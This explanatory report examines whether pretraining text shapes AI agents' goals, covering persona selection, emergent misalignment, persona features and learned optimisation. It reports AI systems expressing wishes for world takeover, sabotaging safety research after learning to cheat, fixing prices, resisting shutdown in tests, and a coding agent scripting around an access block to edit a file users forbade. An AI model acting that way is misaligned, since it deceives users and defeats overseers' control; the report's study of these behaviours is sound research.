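# Does Pretraining on Text Shape the Goals of AI Agents?

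## How a text model becomes an agent

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a series of actions, observing the result of each before choosing the next. Coding agents edit files and run tests, shopping agents place orders, and robot controllers move arms. Most of them started out as large language models, which are neural networks that developers first train to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. Developers call this stage pretraining. They then train the models for conversation, tool use or movement.

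Pretraining text is full of people pursuing goals, and it includes many stories about machines that do the same. Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over into the finished agent. Agents clearly keep abilities from pretraining, such as writing Python, but it is harder to establish whether they also keep habits of conduct, and whether any of those habits amount to goals. The answer affects whether a developer should look for the cause of an agent's misbehavior in the pretraining documents, the rewards used in later training, or the instructions given to the model.

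### Predicting text about people

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, it outputs a probability p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) for every token that could come next. The pretraining objective, which makes no reference to people, is to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining does this by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

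Predicting text involves predicting people, because people wrote the text and appear in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a base model, which is a model that has only been pretrained. The model completed a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the completion, David writes a lukewarm reference. A model that didn't track David's ambition would have rated a glowing reference at least as likely. Training a model to predict accurately therefore favours internal machinery that tracks what characters want.

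Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. Type A believed one set of statements, type B believed a different set, and the third type believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted a type B author, and 36% fitted only the third type. A simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for type A articles, the network produced type A text 89% of the time.

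These toy authors have beliefs but no aims. Andreas gets closer to aims with an older experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer meant to praise or to complain. Setting that unit high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network generated. Andreas argues that the encyclopedia network as a whole has no coherent beliefs, since it contradicts itself from one article to the next, but that it can imitate an author with coherent beliefs once the context establishes which one.

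### What each stage of training optimises

Pretraining is by far the largest stage. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that current practice is to pretrain on trillions of tokens. Pretraining optimises the model to predict the whole corpus accurately, including the ugly parts.

Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage that usually keeps the prediction objective but changes the documents. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines the stage by its amount of data, which is less than in pretraining and more than in the training that follows. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the mixture shifts from general web text towards better material rich in code, science and reasoning, while the size of each weight adjustment shrinks almost to zero. Developers mostly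 use midtraining to improve abilities; *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long inputs. They can also use it to shape conduct. Marks and colleagues report that Anthropic, their employer, has used it to train on stories of AI systems behaving admirably.

Post-training covers everything after that, and *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) divides its methods into two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses that someone has chosen as good, using the same arithmetic as in pretraining. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, describes a known weakness of imitation in agents. A small departure from the examples takes the agent into situations that no example covers, and errors accumulate.

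In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own outputs instead of example answers. A grader scores the outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a second model that predicts human preferences, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. For agents, the score often comes only at the end of a long episode, so it rewards an outcome without specifying how to reach it. An output that the model never produces never gets a score, so the model's behaviour at the start of RL limits what RL can find.

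### Three routes from model to agent

The cheapest way to turn a text model into an agent is to put it inside a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control loop that let it act. The scaffold changes the text the model receives but not its weights. In Xu's description of the loop, the system collects an observation, retrieves relevant memories, has the model propose an action, checks the proposal, carries it out, updates the memory, and then repeats the process.

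The text a scaffold gives a model can carry a goal. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a simulated character, built by Park and colleagues, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The scaffold passed this goal to the agent's planning module along with a summary of recent events, and a party took shape over a day of conversations. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, offer a way to check whether such a goal depends on the scaffold. Restarting the agent with nothing carried over removes whatever the context held and leaves whatever the weights hold. By that test, the goal of planning the party belongs to the scaffold, though the agent's manner of inviting people may well belong to the weights.

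Developers can also post-train the model on tasks with tools, either by having it imitate recorded sessions or by rewarding results. This changes the weights, and no part of the earlier learning is guaranteed to survive. But training starts from the pretrained weights, and the model still acts by writing text, even when the text is a command to a web browser. Marks and colleagues note that methods for reading a base model's internal concepts typically also work on the post-trained version. They warn that concepts carried over from pretraining may be easier to read than new ones, which would make the overlap look larger than it is.

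The remaining route is to build a robot controller from a pretrained model. A vision-language-action model starts from a network pretrained on images and text, and developers train it to output movements. In one experiment, *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares four output modules, or "heads", that all start from the same pretrained checkpoint, π0.5. The instruction is a sentence about putting alphabet soup in a basket, and the training data are two demonstrations, one passing to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. The model still starts from pretraining and takes its instruction in words, but it outputs movements, so a tendency that showed up as phrasing may have no counterpart in how an arm moves. Xu also describes a looser arrangement in which a language model plans and separately trained controllers move the machine. The language model's weights can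 stay unchanged in that arrangement, so for the purposes of this report the system is a scaffold connected to a robot.

### Prior, disposition and goal

The *pretraining prior* is the distribution of behaviours a model would show in a given situation from pretraining alone. Researchers can estimate it by putting a base model in the situation many times and counting how often each behaviour occurs. The estimate applies only to that situation and wording, since a different prompt may give a different result.

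A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes dispositions by their stimulus conditions and manifestations: fragile things break when struck, though it is hard to list every stimulus and every kind of breaking. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis states the simplest analysis, that a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if it would give r on undergoing s, but he agrees with C. B. Martin that this fails as a strict definition. For a language model, a statistical version is enough, namely how often the model gives r across many situations of kind s. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish a disposition, which is what the machine does when its abilities are intact, from an ability, which is what it can do when the situation calls for it.

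A *goal* is an outcome that a system steers towards by different routes when circumstances change. The idea comes from the philosophy of biology. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) describes two marks of it, persistence and plasticity. A homing torpedo shows persistence when it turns back towards a ship after a pod of whales has drawn it off course. It shows plasticity when it finds the ship whether it starts from the south or the west. Both marks come in degrees. A ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, and Lee and McShea accept that their measures alone are not enough to decide whether to call a system goal-directed. A system can have a goal in this sense without having feelings or awareness.

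### The blocked-route test

The definitions suggest testing a system by blocking its usual route to an outcome and seeing whether it finds another route to the same outcome.

A hypothetical agent runs a small candle shop, answering customers and ordering wax by email. Its owner notices that it haggles over every quote, which usually works and keeps costs low. The agent may simply have a habit of answering a quoted price with a counter-offer, as people do in many negotiations on the web. Or it may be pursuing low costs, with haggling as its usual method. Both explanations predict that it will haggle over the next ordinary quote too, so the owner has to change something about the situation to tell them apart.

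| What the owner changes | Haggling is a habit | The agent steers towards low costs |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier stops negotiating; a rival sells the same wax for less | Keeps sending counter-offers, or pays the full price | Switches to the rival, or finds some other saving |
| The supplier adds a 5% fee to negotiated orders | Haggles and pays more | Stops haggling |
| A sponsor refunds everything the shop spends on wax | Haggles as before | Haggles less, or stops |

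The supplier's refusal to negotiate blocks the route to the goal. The sponsor's refund leaves the route open but removes the reason to take it, which animal researchers call outcome devaluation. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes the classic version, in which experimenters pair a food with an injection of lithium chloride so that the animal learns to avoid the food. The animal then stops actions aimed at getting the food but continues habitual ones.

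The result can be misread in several ways. An agent that pays the full price may not know how to look for other suppliers, so the owner should also run a copy with an explicit order to find cheaper wax. If the copy succeeds, the agent had the ability. Switching suppliers could itself be a second habit, since shopkeepers in books also walk away after a refusal. The evidence for a goal is stronger if the agent saves money in ways that have little in common and stops using all of them once savings are worthless. The owner may also have guessed the wrong goal. An agent that aims to win negotiations would pass over the cheaper supplier and look for someone else to haggle with. And if the agent's instructions include "keep costs down", the goal may have come from there, which the owner can check by restarting the agent without that line.

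Researchers have run versions of this test on real agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text mazes to a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the target in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. They conjecture that the agent learned to seek keys in training, because keys in games mean progress. That is plausible, but the system prompt also explained what keys were, which may have been enough to cause the behaviour. The target itself came from the prompt, so the experiment shows the agent pursuing a goal it was given rather than one it inherited from training.

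Failure is harder to interpret. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, forced a 32-billion-parameter coding model to begin a line of code in a particular way, then checked whether it still completed the intended subtask. It did so 97% of the time after a helpful start, 63% after an odd but harmless one, and 15% after a misleading one from which it could still recover. The model had no chance to reason first. In some of the failures, the researchers could still read the right subtask from its internal state. A low score on a blocked route may therefore reflect a lack of skill, or of room to plan, in a system that was working towards the right outcome.

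*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the more basic objection that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure only reports how well a formal model fits the system. This doesn't undermine the shop test, which compares two descriptions of the same agent by how well they predict what happens after the supplier refuses to negotiate.

### What an agent might inherit, and what "shape" can mean

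An agent might get abilities, dispositions or goals from text. In the candle shop, writing a persuasive counter-offer is an ability, sending one after every quote is a disposition, and keeping costs low would be a goal. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the next. A base model might haggle expertly when it writes as a character in a bazaar but never when it writes as a clerk in a bank. Most experiments measure abilities or dispositions, which only requires counting successes or choices. Showing that a model has a goal requires testing it with varied obstacles, and showing that the goal came from pretraining also requires comparing models with different pretraining.

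"Shape" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a tendency persists, so that a model that haggled before post-training still haggles afterward. It can also mean that pretraining determines where later training ends up. Suppose two shop agents earn the same rewards for profit, but one becomes a haggler and the other a bulk buyer because each already did a little of that after pretraining. The rewards may have made the final habit far stronger than anything in the base model, but the pretraining text determined which habit they strengthened.

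Or pretraining may fill gaps that later training left. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with making paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal. Because the opening words presupposed a secret goal, the result shows what the model takes from text when it has to name one, but not that it pursues making paperclips.

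There are three competing views of where an agent's goals come from. The first, persona selection, is that the agent is a character learned from text, which post-training picks out and refines. The second is that reward training creates the goals, and pretraining mainly supplies the abilities to pursue them. The third, intermediate view is that the agent inherits tendencies from text, and reward training strengthens those that earn reward and weakens the rest.

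## The view that agents are characters learned from text

People who hold this view compare a language model to a novelist and an AI agent to one of the novelist's characters. When a shopkeeper in a novel schemes to ruin a rival, the scheme belongs to the shopkeeper, and a reader who understands the shopkeeper can guess what happens next. The argument that AI agents work in the same way has four steps:

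1. Pretraining produces a simulator, meaning a network that can continue a text in the manner of a huge number of characters.
2. The simulator has no aims of its own.
3. Post-training refines one character, usually called the Assistant, and makes it the default.
4. When the finished agent pursues a goal, the goal is the Assistant's.

One can accept that base models imitate many characters and still doubt that the Assistant accounts for everything an agent pursues. Even Marks and colleagues, who have stated the view most fully, are unsure whether the Assistant does.

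### One network, many characters

Andreas treats writing as an action that follows from the writer's beliefs and desires, so a good predictor has to guess who is writing. If c stands for a kind of writer, an ideal predictor would calculate

p(next word | text so far) = Σ_c p(next word | c, text so far) × p(c | text so far)

The predictor would estimate what each kind of writer would write next, and weight each estimate by the chance that this kind of writer produced the text so far. Andreas gives the example of a passage about the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so the corpus as a whole is little help. A good continuation depends on guessing what else someone who does believe it would believe.

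A real network does not have to compute the sum explicitly, though the network trained on the toy encyclopedia learned something close to it. Andreas claims only that full-sized models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs and goals, and that these models have goals in the sense that a robot's motion planner does.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, call the network a simulator, an idea they credit to the pseudonymous writer janus. They compare it to an improvising performer because it doesn't settle on a character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks it yes-or-no questions. A human player would have chosen an object at the start, but the chatbot has written nothing down, so its answers only need to be consistent with one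 another. If the person asks for the object and then has the chatbot generate that reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers. Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character works the same way. The conversation so far rules out some characters, and the rest remain possible. If they are right, an agent's character could be partly undecided when it starts a job, and events during the job could settle it.

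### Why the simulator is supposed to have no aims

According to Shanahan and colleagues, the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions". Pretraining only improved its predictions, and predicting accurately doesn't involve favouring one character over another. For example, a base model that continues the record of a chess game has to supply good moves for both White and Black. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the base model has no true voice that users could expose by tricking a chatbot into making threats. They attribute the threats to one more character, since the training text contains plenty of disagreeable people.

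This argument is based on how training works, not on measurements, and it concerns base models, before any reinforcement learning. It is also less reassuring than it may sound, because Shanahan and colleagues point out that once a model can act through tools such as email, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character who does so "starts to look a little moot". For example, a model playing an embezzler could move real money if it had access to a bank account.

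### How post-training fills in the Assistant

Developers can get a rough assistant without any post-training by giving a base model a script of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant and letting it write the assistant's next line. Marks and colleagues describe an early version of this method that put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. With such a script, the model is plainly predicting what a character, the Assistant, would say.

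Marks and colleagues hold that this remains true after post-training. In their *persona selection model*, a persona is a character with traits and aims that a model can simulate. On this account, post-training changes how the network represents the Assistant, including the Assistant's knowledge, sense of humour, preferences and goals, but the network still predicts what the Assistant would do.

Developers specify only part of an assistant's character. In *the void*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues that most or all of the notable qualities of today's assistants came either from choices people made early on, perhaps without much thought, or from models filling in details that nobody had specified. One obvious source for those details is what people have written about AI.

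Marks and colleagues collect cases that look like this kind of filling in. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. It is hard to think of a reward that would have favoured mentioning the blazer, but the detail fits a person making a delivery.

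Claude Opus 4's answer about paperclips belongs with these cases. It followed a prefilled opening that presupposed a secret goal. The model named the goal, planned to keep the conversation away from it, and then gave an ordinary answer about how it differed from other assistants. It had picked up the stock character's secrecy along with the paperclips. Marks and colleagues also mention that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips. That would be better evidence than the prefilled answer, but they don't report how often it happens or what prompts it.

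### Fine-tuning as conditioning

The same post describes a stricter version of the idea, in which further training works like updating hypotheses on evidence. The network begins with many hypotheses about who the Assistant is. Each training example raises the weight of the characters likely to respond that way.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what this predicts. Suppose the Assistant is either a helpful programmer or a saboteur, and the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the helpful programmer. In a training example, the Assistant slips a security hole into a customer's code without mentioning it. Say a saboteur would do this half the time and a helpful programmer once in a hundred times. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the ratio of these chances:

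odds of saboteur = (1 / 1,000) × (0.5 / 0.01) = 1 / 20

A second example of the same kind makes the odds 5 to 2 in the saboteur's favour. Since saboteurs do other harmful things too, the model should now behave worse on subjects unrelated to code.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning aligned models on conversations in which the assistant wrote code with security vulnerabilities made them give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Some answers expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*. According to a follow-up study, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but presented as educational.

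The educational code control is the more interesting of the two, because the model still learns to write insecure code. The calculation explains why the result differs. If the user asks for a security hole, a helpful programmer and a saboteur would both probably comply, say 90% of the time, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1,000. Developers can use this by adding a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. Marks and colleagues report that at Anthropic, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, and that explicitly asking for the cheating during training removed that desire.

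A sceptic could object that the theory would also have fit the opposite result. Well-meaning people who don't know better write much of the insecure code on the web. If the calculation included a careless programmer, a hundred times as common as the saboteur and just as likely to leave a security hole, that programmer would still be a hundred times as likely after any number of insecure examples. The model should then become sloppy but remain friendly. If Betley and colleagues had found that, supporters could have counted it as a success too.

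The answer depends on how deliberate the security holes look. The examples favour a saboteur only if a saboteur is more likely to write them than a careless programmer, and the theory does not specify the relative likelihood in advance. Other results are harder to reinterpret. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to write that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century. Few modern writers use those names, so a nineteenth-century author is by far the most likely source. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of a sentence saying that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so. This fits the idea that the network learns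 about a character from any text that describes it.

The theory has more trouble explaining the effects that remain after inoculation. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested models that had been trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models showed no broad misalignment when they had no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation) or one telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. But the system prompt "You are evil" brought the misalignment back fairly easily. "You write insecure code" also did so to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had some effect.

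A model told to be evil can be expected to play an evil character, but an instruction to write secure code is, if anything, evidence of a conscientious one. More likely, the model behaved evilly after that instruction because it had come to associate evil behaviour with instructions about coding, and the mention of code was enough to trigger it. A defender of the persona view can say that the network learned about an Assistant who is malicious in coding jobs. That may be right, but such a character looks more like a collection of habits tied to particular situations than a person with stable aims.

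### Characters inside the network

If fine-tuning selects among characters learned in pretraining, researchers should be able to find those characters inside the network before and after fine-tuning. They record the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks these down into *features*, each of which tends to be active on a certain kind of text. Researchers can then *steer* the model by adding a feature to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes.

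*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) did this with GPT-4o. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the base model as it processed its own pretraining data, so the features predate post-training. They then looked for features that, when artificially activated, pushed the finished model towards misalignment. In the pretraining data, the most effective one was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In real chatbot conversations, it was active on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and especially on those that try to change the model's understanding of who the assistant is. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Marks and colleagues add that fine-tuning on the harmful data makes such features more active, and that steering with this one can suppress misaligned behaviour as well as produce it.

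Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four models with public weights. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behavior. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, and found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. The search shows which texts activate the features, but someone would have to pretrain a model without those texts to show that they created the features.

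The Assistant also seems to derive from characters already in the base model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a hive. For each role, they used five sets of instructions and 240 questions, then averaged the activations over the answers that were sufficiently in character. This gave each role a position in a space of possible characters. In all three models, the main dimension of this space ran from fantastical or bohemian figures to professional ones such as evaluators, reviewers and analysts. The default Assistant was 3% of the way from the professional end to the other.

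They defined the *Assistant Axis* as the direction from the average role to the default Assistant. Steering away from the Assistant along this axis made the models more likely to adopt an assigned role as their identity. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its own name and developer. After steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

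To test whether the axis exists before post-training, Lu and colleagues extracted it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer their base models. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 completions at each steering strength. With steering towards the Assistant, more of the speakers in the completions were therapists and consultants, fewer had a religious calling, and they described themselves as friendlier and kinder. The base models therefore already had a direction for helpful professional people. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant is based mainly on these human characters, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

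This is good evidence that post-training reuses characters from pretraining, but it does not show how much post-training adds, because the researchers took an axis from the finished models and tested its effect in the base models. The evidence also concerns the kind of person speaking, which is closer to a disposition than a goal. The same is true of the work on misaligned personas. Researchers counted harmful answers but did not test whether a model would find another route to a harmful outcome if they blocked the first.

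Lu and colleagues also found that post-training ties a model only loosely to its default character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 exchanges, the models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or asked about the model's own nature. Models far from the Assistant end were more likely to comply with a harmful request. Preventing the activations from falling below a typical Assistant level cut harmful responses to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing scores on tests of ability. The models' stability while coding is mildly encouraging for coding agents, but these conversations were much shorter than the hours of unsupervised work an agent might do.

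### Is the Assistant the only source of goals?

In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to run a business for maximum profit, and it colluded with other sellers to fix prices. If the persona view is complete, the collusion came from the Assistant character, and anyone who understood that character well enough could have predicted it. If the view is incomplete, some other part of the system may also have goals. This is possible in principle, because networks that learn Go by RL from a random starting point become very good at winning without having learned any characters from text.

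Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect goals to come from characters anyway. The first is that post-training may mostly draw out what the model has already learned. They admit that the evidence for this is mixed, since models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, but small models have apparently learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. The second is that a network that can already simulate people pursuing goals can reuse that ability to meet the demands of post-training, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to different purposes in different vertebrates instead of growing a new limb each time. The comparison works best when training rewards behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could show, and less well for training on something like industrial sensor readings, where there is no obvious human character to adapt.

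They describe several ways the network and the Assistant might be related. In the *operating-system* picture, the network is a neutral engine that runs characters, and only the characters have goals. In a strict version of this picture, the network only predicts text, even after post-training. In a looser version, post-training can add simple machinery, such as a filter that blocks sexual content.

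The opposite view is known as the *shoggoth*, after a tentacled monster. In this view, the network has its own aims, possibly ones no human would recognise. It plays the Assistant because doing so serves those aims, and it could stop in unfamiliar circumstances. The Assistant's character would then be a poor guide to what the system might do.

In the *router* picture, post-training builds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. Suppose a network can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. With the switch, the system would deceive its users even though neither character lies, and testing Alice's honesty would not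 reveal this. A router could also produce goal-directed behaviour, for instance by switching to whichever character keeps a user talking. Marks and colleagues expect any such goal to be fairly easy to predict from the training that produced it.

In the best-known experiment on the question, researchers wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the task is to calculate the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, which earlier tests had identified as one of the tasks the model most prefers. If it lands tails, the task is to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of those it least prefers. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to supply it in the user's voice rather than the Assistant's. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

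The researchers repeated this with five preferred tasks, five dispreferred tasks and both assignments of heads and tails, making 50 versions. The finished model strongly favoured whichever side led to the preferred task, so a bias towards the word "heads" can't explain the result. The base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%, which supports the claim that a simulator starts out with no preference of its own, at least for coin flips.

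The result counts against the strict operating-system picture. A pure predictor should treat heads and tails as equally likely, and the speaker was the user, whose coin flips do not depend on the Assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues suggest that, on the looser version of this picture, the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. On the shoggoth picture, the network itself has taken on preferences that match the Assistant's. They also consider whether the network has learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like. The router picture does not offer an obvious explanation, since choosing between heads and tails is not choosing between characters.

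The published example may also have a simpler explanation. Its dispreferred task is dangerous, and a network trained to avoid text that leads towards harm might avoid "tails" for that reason alone. The same model always changed the subject when researchers gave it the beginning of a document on making anthrax, even though the text included no user or assistant. A cleaner test would pair two harmless tasks, one that the model prefers and a tedious one that it tends to avoid. If the model still leaned towards the preferred task, researchers could look for the same bias in text further and further from any conversation with an assistant. Traits that leaked from the assistant character should fade with distance, while a network with its own aims should keep steering towards them wherever its words affect the outcome, and should find another way when one is blocked.

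So far there is little sign of that kind of steering. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. They find that outside conversations, post-trained models typically show no more sign of coherent goals than base models do. This weighs against a strong shoggoth, meaning a network with aims of its own, but a network that pursued its aims only in unusual circumstances would produce the same results.

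Marks and colleagues also report features that exist only in post-trained models. In one study these made up less than 1% of the total. They tend to concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, and the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Post-training therefore adds something new, which is again a problem for the strict operating-system picture. The looser version can treat a refusal feature as a filter, and features for the conversation markers could be part of a router, since they help the network track whose turn it is. The new features give the shoggoth picture little support. They show that post-training can add machinery, but none of those listed looks like a plan for the future. Their small number doesn't show that they are unimportant, since a single feature was enough to make GPT-4o's answers misaligned.

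Some of the strongest doubts about this view come from people sympathetic to it. One commenter on *the void* argues that the character a model has absorbed can't simply be the Assistant its developers described. The Assistant says it would not resist being shut down, yet models have resisted shutdown in tests. This doesn't refute the persona view, since characters in fiction also misjudge themselves, but it means developers can't learn an agent's goals by interviewing it. nostalgebraist, who wrote *the void*, reports in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* (2026) that the personas of recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 seem less coherent than those of older ones, even as the models become more capable. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but if it is correct, developers will be less able to predict what an agent will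 do from knowing its character.

The theory also risks explaining too much. Assistants make mistakes that no human character would, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Marks and colleagues treat these as failures to portray the character properly. That explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but applying it to every strange action would make the theory impossible to refute. They say that output serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against the theory, but nobody has a reliable way to recognise such output.

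Marks and colleagues think the answer may change as developers do more post-training, because longer training gives a network more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but they had no sense that the persona view became a worse guide to their models' behaviour that year.

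## The view that reward training makes the goals

Some researchers think reward training creates an AI agent's goals, so they expect character to explain agents less and less well. Suppose the owner of the candle shop trains the agent on thousands of simulated months of trading and rewards it for each month's profit. On this view, the agent will end up pursuing whatever made the months profitable, and the kind of shopkeeper it resembled at the start will hardly matter.

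The goals that reward training produces might belong to the network itself rather than to any character it plays, as in the shoggoth picture. Or reward might change the Assistant character until it no longer resembles anyone in the pretraining text. Either way, the more RL an agent has had, the less its goals should depend on that text.

### Goals without any text

Networks that learned Go from a random starting point are the clearest case of goals that did not come from text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AlphaGo, which began by imitating human players, with its successor AlphaZero, which skipped that stage and became stronger through self-play alone. Winning is AlphaZero's goal by the blocked-route test, because it keeps finding other routes to a win when its opponents block one.

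AlphaZero is an imperfect model for language agents, though. Its programmers gave it a procedure for searching through future moves, so training did not produce all of its goal-seeking. Developers also can't yet train a language agent with reward alone. As Shen and colleagues point out, the number of possible outputs is enormous, and a network with random weights would almost never earn a reward. RL for language models therefore starts from a pretrained network, which can already imitate many kinds of people pursuing many kinds of goals. AlphaZero shows that reward can produce a goal in a network that starts with random weights, but not that it would do so in a pretrained one.

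### Learned optimisation

The theory behind this view predates today's agents. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what training optimises a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

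Training is also a search through possible settings of a network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimiser* and its criterion, which in RL is generally the expected reward, the *base objective*. The network that training finds may run a search of its own. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, from the Greek for "below", and its criterion the *mesa-objective*. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good performance during training.

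They illustrate the gap with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It earns

- base objective: 1 for reaching a door, 0 otherwise

but in these mazes it would earn exactly the same from

- alternative objective: 1 for reaching something red, 0 otherwise.

If all the doors in an agent's training mazes are red and nothing else is, the agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to reach doors or red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may then head for the doors, or it may navigate just as skilfully to the furniture. Evolution is a looser parallel, since it selected people for spreading their genes, but people plan for other things and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues present this only as an analogy and, to some extent, as proof that goals can differ from what was selected for.

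Their definition concerns what happens inside a network, so behaviour alone can't show that a system meets it. An agent could pass a blocked-route test by having a separate habit for each obstacle. The theory also leaves open where a mesa-objective comes from. In a pretrained network, RL might build a new one, or it might find one among the aims the network already represents in order to predict people. Supporters of the reward view need a further reason to expect RL to build a new one.

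### The argument from growing RL

AI Futures Project writes scenarios about future AI, and some readers worry that stories about murderous machines will teach real ones to behave the same way. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that pretraining influences a model's alignment much less than two kinds of post-training do.

One piece of evidence comes from training in values. The group notes that Claude 4 behaves mostly like the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be, and not like the Terminator. It also seems to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most people who write on the internet care less about and most fictional robots don't share. This is fair evidence that post-training can outweigh the average of the pretraining text. But someone who holds the persona view would expect it too, since the pretraining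 text includes some altruists who care about animals, and post-training can pick out an unusual character.

Agents are also trained on problems with checkable answers, such as coding, mathematics and web browsing. The AI Futures Project expects this practice to create goals that help with almost any task, including success and power, even though the tasks themselves look neutral about values. It cites an incident at the software company Replit, in which a coding agent edited a critical file after users told it not to. When Replit blocked the agent's access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the edit for it.

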